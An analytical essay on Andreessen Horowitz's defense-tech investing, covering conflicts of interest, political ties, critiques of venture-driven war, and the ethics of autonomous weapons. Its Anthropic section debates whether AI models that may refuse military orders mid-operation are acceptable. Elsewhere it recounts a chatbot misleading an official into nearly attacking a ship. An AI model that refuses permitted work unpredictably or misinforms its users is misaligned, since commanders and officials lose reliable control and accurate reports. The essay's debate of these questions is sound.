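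Democratic senators have questioned the role of Donald Trump Jr., the president's son. In January 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited reports that he had helped screen candidates for top Pentagon jobs and checked whether they wanted to spend more on drones. It also quoted him saying that his fund understood the administration's aims because it had "helped craft some of the messaging". In May, in a list of questions from her office, Warren asked Hegseth whether officials Trump Jr. had screened later took part in decisions about companies he had invested in.

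Warren asked for information about Trump Jr., not a16z, and did not announce a finding. If officials favored Anduril for his sake, a16z would profit as a shareholder without having done anything to influence them.

### Project Meridian

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of the technology the military will need for future wars. Palmer Luckey, a cofounder of Anduril, directs it with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. The study's findings are due by January 28, 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*). It covers fields including AI, autonomy and robotics, which are Anduril's business, and a16z owns shares in both Anduril and Musk's SpaceX.

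Luckey's conflict of interest is more direct than Andreessen's. The Defense Policy Board discusses strategy, whereas Meridian is supposed to identify weapons and propose ways to develop and field them, so Luckey could recommend the kind of product his own company makes. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, wrote that the project puts contractors in charge of planning the military's future and creates "innumerable conflicts of interest". He also complained that the Pentagon had released little beyond a four-paragraph memo. The memo does not name the outside organization through which the Pentagon will run the study.

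At the same event, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with its own budget and purchasing authority. The command could become a major customer for Anduril and its competitors. A former Pentagon official told Turse to "expect a fiasco financially".

But the Pentagon says it will publish Meridian's main report and keep an annex classified. Readers can then compare the public recommendations with what Anduril and SpaceX sell. There is no public evidence that a16z arranged Luckey's role.

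### Ties to Trump and Vance

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024 and presented the decision as a matter of policy. Earlier that month, they had argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) that bad government policy was now the biggest threat to startups, which they call "Little Tech". They objected to the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, its approach to AI and its proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, meaning profits on shares the owner has not yet sold.

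They have since become close to the administration. Andreessen gave $4.5 million to one super PAC supporting Trump in the 2024 campaign and $3 million to another in spring 2025. He said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, helping with hiring and policy. Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, spoke at the firm's American Dynamism Summit in March 2025 and argued that the technology industry and the populist right could be allies.

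A month earlier, the practice had hired Daniel Penny, a former Marine, to work on investments. A New York jury had recently acquitted him of criminally negligent homicide after he put Jordan Neely, a homeless man, in a fatal chokehold on the subway. Many conservatives saw Penny as a hero, and critics took the hire as a political statement. They may have been right, but the hire doesn't show whether the firm influenced a contract.

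Writing on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) argues in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* that the founders cared more about access than about AI policy. He relies partly on their July 2024 podcast, in which they complained at length that Biden would not meet them and that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen requests. They then described a three-hour dinner with Trump and their friendship with his family. But they also said they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so they did have access to senior officials in his administration.

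Masnick also points to June 2026, when the Trump administration made Anthropic turn off two of its AI models and made OpenAI limit the release of one of its own. The firm's founders had attacked Biden for supposedly planning to hold back powerful models, but Masnick heard no protest from them this time.

Their silence is consistent with his theory, but one would also expect it from investors who had got much of what they wanted and did not want to risk the rest. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Bloomberg reported that a16z helped influence the contents of the December order. That report is the best evidence that the firm shaped a federal decision, although the order concerned AI rules rather than weapons, and lobbying for such an order is legal. The report also makes it hard to separate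 access and policy as motives, because the founders may have wanted access in order to change policy.

### How the firm and its defenders reply

The firm acknowledges that it stands to gain. "Obviously there's self-interest," Andreessen said of its advocacy for startups, in a conversation quoted in Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century*. Henry Farrell, the political scientist who writes that newsletter, thinks it would be a mistake to ignore the founders' financial interests or to see only cynicism. They may sincerely believe that what is good for startups is good for the country. Their candor answers the charge of hypocrisy but does not help the public judge the advice Andreessen gives in private.

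The founders also say they support or oppose politicians "regardless of party". This is largely true for Congress. Leading the Future and Fairshake back candidates from both parties, and a Republican consultant and a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer run Leading the Future together. But Andreessen's presidential donations went to Trump.

Andreessen and Horowitz also argue that startups have to engage in politics because large companies already do. They say established companies use their influence to obtain rules that newcomers cannot meet, creating a monopoly or cartel. The argument has some force in defense, where the older contractors have spent decades learning a system that startups find baffling. But it applies equally to startups that succeed. The founders' own list of companies that started small includes Lockheed, which later merged into what is now the largest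 prime contractor. Anduril is growing rapidly and has lobbyists, and it may soon have its own reasons to keep newcomers out.

Defenders of the advisory posts say that the Pentagon needs people who understand drones and AI, and that most of those people have worked or invested in the industry. The Next Web accepts that this is partly true but notes that an interested party would make the same argument. The Pentagon could reduce conflicts of interest and keep the expertise, for example by publishing which subjects each adviser has stepped aside from, or by inviting investors to testify before the board instead of sitting on it.

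The military's interest in startups also predates Trump. Biden's Pentagon set up the Office of Strategic Capital in 2022 and a year later announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The $760 million that Anduril received in the earlier of the Guardian's two periods came under Biden. So a16z's friendship with Trump probably did not create the policy of buying from startups, though it could still affect which startups benefit most.

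## Does the practice encourage war and discourage caution about AI?

If investors can change what the Pentagon buys, they may also change how it fights. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, has argued this in detail. She writes about defense venture capital as a whole, but names a16z among its most influential firms.

### From venture returns to the battlefield

In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, Schwarz (2025) writes that about 6% of venture deals produce 60% of the returns, so funds need a few companies to grow very large. This pressure is worse in defense, because prime contractors usually buy startups at a multiple of one or two, while the buyer of a software startup might pay 10 or 15. A defense startup therefore has to grow large enough to list on the stock exchange, which only about 1% of startups manage. Investors call this kind of growth "blitzscaling",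 which means putting speed ahead of efficiency even when the outcome is uncertain.

Growth on that scale needs a customer that buys quickly. Two founders of the Pentagon's startup office wrote that no chief executive who needs revenue before the next fundraising round can wait two years for a contract. So investors press the Pentagon to change. Schwarz documents this pressure well. Thirteen venture firms and defense companies wrote to the defense secretary in 2023 to ask for reforms, and more than 50 former Pentagon officials now work for venture firms. But when Palantir, a data analysis company, sued the Army in 2016 for shutting it out of a competition, it won, which suggests the old system was sometimes unfair as well as slow.

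Schwarz argues that the armed forces have adopted the investors' attitude to risk. A 2022 Pentagon guide to prototypes recommends "fail fast, fail cheap", and the military makes more use of flexible agreements with less oversight. At a16z's American Dynamism Summit in 2024, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said moving fast and breaking things was necessary to win wars, as long as nobody broke the law or the Constitution.

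This step is more of an inference, because the fact that officials and investors now talk alike doesn't show who persuaded whom. The more flexible purchasing rules that Schwarz cites date from 2020, two years before a16z launched the practice, and the war in Ukraine gave officials their own reasons to hurry. Failing fast in tests can also keep bad weapons from reaching troops.

Finally, she argues that the harm falls on people with no say, above all civilians near the fighting. She expects hurried buying to put flawed AI weapons into use, but gives no case in which a venture-backed weapon killed civilians because it was rushed. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, in which AI guided drones toward fuel canisters without operator control. One drone went off course and killed three people who were running for shelter.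 Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. Because the drones were Russian, the deaths are evidence of the danger of AI weapons but not of venture capital's effects.

Schwarz also suggests that "perhaps the best catalyst" for the industry's growth is war, or at least the embrace of its possibility. Her own account better supports the claim about possibility. She points out that investors can profit from a crisis that never happens, because they may have sold their shares by then. If so, they only need governments to fear a war and buy weapons for it. That gives them a reason to exaggerate threats, which she believes they do about China. She also accepts that the Pentagon might benefit from an overhaul and that some autonomy could help in combat.

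In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, Schwarz (2026) argues that startups exaggerate because they have to show progress every 18 to 24 months to raise more money. She also thinks a16z and a few other firms have made displays of force seem like the normal way to keep the peace. Part of her evidence is a 2011 blog post in which Horowitz praised the "wartime CEO", but that post was about running a company, and a16z did not invest in Anduril until eight years later.

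Schwarz's example from Ukraine is stronger. Ukrainian soldiers earn points (40 for destroying a tank, about a dozen for killing a Russian soldier) that they exchange for weapons. Startups raise their valuations by testing products at the front, so their investors gain while the war lasts. But Russia started the war, and Schwarz does not identify any conflict that investors caused or prolonged.

### The record of "miracle weapons"

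Investors could also make war more likely by persuading governments that new technology will make victory easy. Michael Brenes and William Hartung reviewed earlier promises of this kind in *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* (2024), published by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint.

In Vietnam, the US military used sensors and communications networks to find enemy fighters in the jungle. General William Westmoreland thought this "electronic battlefield" might change war as much as the tank had. The North Vietnamese evaded it with decoys, including fake bridges, and the United States lost. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that a laser-guided bomb could destroy a target in one shot. Congress's auditors found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions.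 Drones and precision strikes later failed to defeat the Taliban in 20 years of fighting.

These cases show that better weapons could not make up for a bad strategy. The weapons may still have made a difference, since the Gulf War coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait within six weeks, but Brenes and Hartung credit that victory mostly to the volume of bombs and the weakness of the Iraqi army.

Their 2024 description of Ukraine as a war of attrition in which conventional weapons mattered most has held up less well, because drones have since become much more important. In *No Man Left Behind*, an essay for a16z, Penny, Oliver and Chen (2026) write that a small attack drone costs $400 to $500, about as much as a mortar round. In June 2025, Ukraine hid 117 of them in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and destroyed or damaged 41 strategic bombers. On parts of the front, drones struck any vehicle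 that spent more than a few seconds in the open during the day.

Cheap drones have changed how the Russian and Ukrainian armies move and fight, but they had not ended the war by September 2026. Their success also doesn't clearly vindicate a16z's companies. The Wall Street Journal found in 2024 that American startups' drones were often expensive, unreliable and hard to repair, and that Ukraine turned to Chinese ones.

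*The First AI War* (Slattery, 2026) cites press reports that the US military relied heavily on the Maven Smart System against Iran. The system, which combines Palantir's software with the AI model Claude, suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. The military still had to hit them, and it used up years' worth of Tomahawk missiles in four weeks. Finding targets faster seems to have increased the need for ordinary munitions.

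Brenes and Hartung want more oversight of venture money in defense, not a ban on it. They want Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995, so that independent experts can check what startups promise. They would also make defense startups disclose their investors, partly because a16z was a potential partner in a $40 billion Saudi plan to invest in AI.

### Accelerationism and the state as customer

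Andreessen set out his beliefs about AI in two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he predicted that AI would improve almost everything people do, including war, because commanders with AI advisers would make better decisions and cause fewer deaths. He called the fear that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that a machine has no wants of its own. He compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, when sincere reformers helped the bootleggers who profited from the ban.

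*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published four months later, endorsed accelerationism by name. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths. He also listed tech ethics, risk management, and trust and safety among the obstacles to progress, as Schwarz notes.

These essays are statements of belief, and events have already tested the prediction about commanders. *The Pentagon Is Eating Silicon Valley*, Matthew Petti's October 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, recounts a CNN story about an official at US Special Operations Command who used a chatbot to write a report about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. The military nearly attacked the ship, which could have started a war with China, before it realized that the chatbot had misled the official. One near miss cannot show that AI advice does more harm than good, because nobody has counted the mistakes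 it prevented.

Andreessen objects to the government as a regulator but not as a buyer or partner. In his first essay, he wanted government and private companies to work together to beat China at AI. This partly explains how a doctrine so hostile to state control fits a practice that depends on the state as a customer. His position is consistent, but it also benefits a firm that sells shares in defense companies.

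But it does weaken his case for trusting the market. A company with many customers loses sales when its product is bad, whereas a weapons maker depends on a few officials and on Congress. In *The War Over Defense Tech*, Glickman (2025) makes the related complaint that defense-tech companies, mainly Palantir and Anduril, praise a strong industrial state while supporting politicians who are taking it apart. Her history also undercuts the idea that great founders built the arms industry on their own, since a government corporation built about 30% of the factory capacity behind American mobilization in the Second World War.

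Petti himself objects that military money draws technology companies away from consumers. He relies on *Valley of Death*, a 2026 book by the journalist Sharon Weinberger. One investor told her that five years earlier all his drone companies were trying to sell deliveries to Walmart, and that they now got 90% of their revenue from the military. Radiant, a16z's reactor company, has also moved toward military work.

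Whether consumers lost anything depends on what these companies would otherwise have sold. If drone delivery had no profitable market, military orders may have kept companies from closing. Military spending can also lead to civilian products, as Glickman shows with the early semiconductor industry. The greater worry is that a company that depends on government contracts will put its effort into shutting out rivals, as many older contractors did.

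### What AI safety advocates object to

A week before Andreessen's first essay, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. AI safety advocates answer the category-error argument by saying that a system can do great damage without wanting anything. They say a badly chosen goal and the means to pursue it would be enough.

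Critics complain that a16z treats caution about AI as an enemy and spends money to prevent binding rules. Johnston's survey for The Midas Project focuses on the lobbying. Someone who sincerely believed that delaying AI causes deaths would probably lobby in the same way, so the lobbying does not prove bad faith. The belief could still be wrong, and if it is, those harmed will include many people who never invested in AI.

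A person could accept these criticisms without opposing weapons as such, and could welcome Saronic's crewless boats while wanting strict rules for general-purpose AI. Mandatory testing of the most powerful models and a ban on autonomous weapons are separate policies, since the first would not stop anyone from building a missile and the second would not affect an office chatbot. The debates over weapons and general-purpose AI overlap when armed forces use general models to choose targets, or when governments cite a race with China as a reason to skip precautions.

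### The Anthropic dispute

Amodei does not oppose military AI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic's contracts barred customers from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

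In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused, and in March he declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

a16z was not a party to the dispute, but Ulevitch took a side. He told Hoffman that he did not want to be the person the military calls before it presses the enter button, and added, "But I also don't have a God complex." In his view, voters choose leaders, leaders make laws, and there is plenty of oversight. He has a financial interest too, since a16z owns part of SpaceX, whose AI company xAI signed the same kind of $200 million military deal as Anthropic.

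The democratic argument is still good. Nobody elected Amodei, and a commander cannot plan around software that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. A federal appeals court accepted the concern about reliability in September, when it upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

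But Anthropic wanted limits written into a contract in advance, not a phone call before each strike, so Ulevitch's enter button describes its request poorly. A supplier also knows where its product is likely to fail. Amodei said that AI was not yet reliable enough to power deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control, according to the German broadcaster DW. That resembles an aircraft maker's warning about safe loads more than an attempt to run foreign policy.

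There is also a moral case for limits. Schwarz (2026) points out in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that not everything lawful is ethical, so a contract that permits any lawful use can permit unethical ones. Andrew Walker, a conservative ethicist, argues in EPPC's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* that AI companies should insist on a human decision before a weapon kills. Congress could write such a rule itself, which would answer Ulevitch's objection about unelected executives. Until it does, the supplier's terms may be one of the few written limits.

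The Pentagon said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might simply define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. If the Pentagon meant what it said, Anthropic's limits should hardly have restricted it. But Anthropic complained that the proposed compromise included legal language that would let officials ignore the safeguards "at will".

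Refusing to buy from Anthropic is also different from punishing it. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case it lost. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request. Ulevitch's remarks were about who should decide how the military uses AI, not whether it should blacklist a company that refuses. A firm that distrusts state control of technology might have been expected to object to the blacklisting.

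### The moral case for autonomous weapons

Supporters of the practice also argue that building these weapons is a duty. In the Washington Post in July 2026, Boyle and Stephens used just war theory, the traditional ethics of when and how to fight, to argue that the United States must build AI weapons first. The theory partly supports this claim. It allows a country to defend itself against aggression and requires soldiers to spare civilians where they can, so a country might have good reason to want stronger and more precise weapons. Boyle and Stephens stand to gain if readers agree, because both of their firms own part of Anduril.

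Penny and colleagues base their case on the promise a democracy makes to its soldiers, that in return for risking their lives they will get every advantage that might bring them home. They argue that sending a 19-year-old to die doing a job a machine can do breaks that promise. Machines using the same navigation and sensing technology can also evacuate the wounded, deliver supplies and clear explosives. Ukrainian units have already used farm drones fitted with stretcher frames where no ambulance could survive.

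The rescue machines are the easiest part to accept. As an example of lethal ones, the essay reimagines the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, in which 26,000 Americans were killed or wounded. In its version, drones map the Japanese tunnels, AI directs strikes on every position at once, and a small team takes the airfields without a beach landing. The example assumes that the targeting system cannot repeat the American commanders' mistake of believing that their bombardment had destroyed most of the defenders. It also gives the defenders no jammers or decoys, although a few fake bridges in Vietnam showed how effective decoys can be.

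Critics say such weapons would make war more likely because leaders will use force more readily when it doesn't get their own soldiers killed. Penny and colleagues reply that nobody says this about body armor, and that it would be wrong to leave soldiers in danger just to restrain politicians. They are right about the duty to soldiers, but the critics' prediction could still be correct. Drones could have a much larger political effect than body armor because they remove the soldier altogether. Requiring a vote in Congress before any long campaign of drone strikes would be one way to restrain leaders while still protecting the troops.

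Another worry is that machines lack a soldier's reluctance to kill. The essay answers that this reluctance never stopped presidents from ordering attacks. That is a reasonable point about how wars begin, but it has little bearing on how armies behave once they are fighting, when a soldier who refuses to shoot civilians can save lives.

Camosy (2026), in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, uses just war theory to reach a different conclusion, that only a human being can judge whether an attack respects civilians and uses proportionate force. Regan and Davidovic take a position between the two. They would allow AI weapons after rigorous testing and careful thought about which tasks to leave to people, and they extend just war theory to cover how a country prepares for war. They see no moral value in being first if it means deploying a weapon before anyone knows how it behaves.

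### Deterrence and the arms race

The strategic argument is that China will build autonomous weapons anyway, so the United States would be weaker if it held back. Camosy describes his opponents' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming, regardless of what the other does, although both would be safer if neither did. Penny and colleagues add that China can already produce far more drones than all of NATO.

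But both sides end up worse off in a prisoner's dilemma, so the dilemma is also an argument for an agreement that each side can verify. Regan and Davidovic warn of a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which then rushes its own weapons into service without proper testing. An American lead could therefore make Chinese weapons less safe, including for Americans. An agreement would be hard to verify, since inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can examine a drone's software. This is also a problem for deterrence, which works only if the other side can see what it would face.

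Penny and colleagues deny that a country with a temporary lead will be tempted to use it. They note that the United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and used none after Japan surrendered. But this is a single case, and cheap drones do not inspire the same dread. They also write that recent American operations against Iran and Venezuela "demonstrated autonomy at strategic effect". In both operations, a country with a technological lead attacked a weaker one, as the critics had predicted.

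The same operations may still have discouraged China from attacking Taiwan, as the authors believe. They interpret China's silence afterward as calculated, but it could have other explanations. Great powers could deter each other while attacking small ones more often, and an investor in drones could profit from both.

O'Connell argues in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that security depends more on respect for law than on having the latest weapons, and that armed force should defend the law, not override it. Her position would be risky if China ignored the same rules. But the nuclear peace that a16z's partners admire also depended on treaties between Washington and Moscow that limited their arsenals and let each side check the other's.
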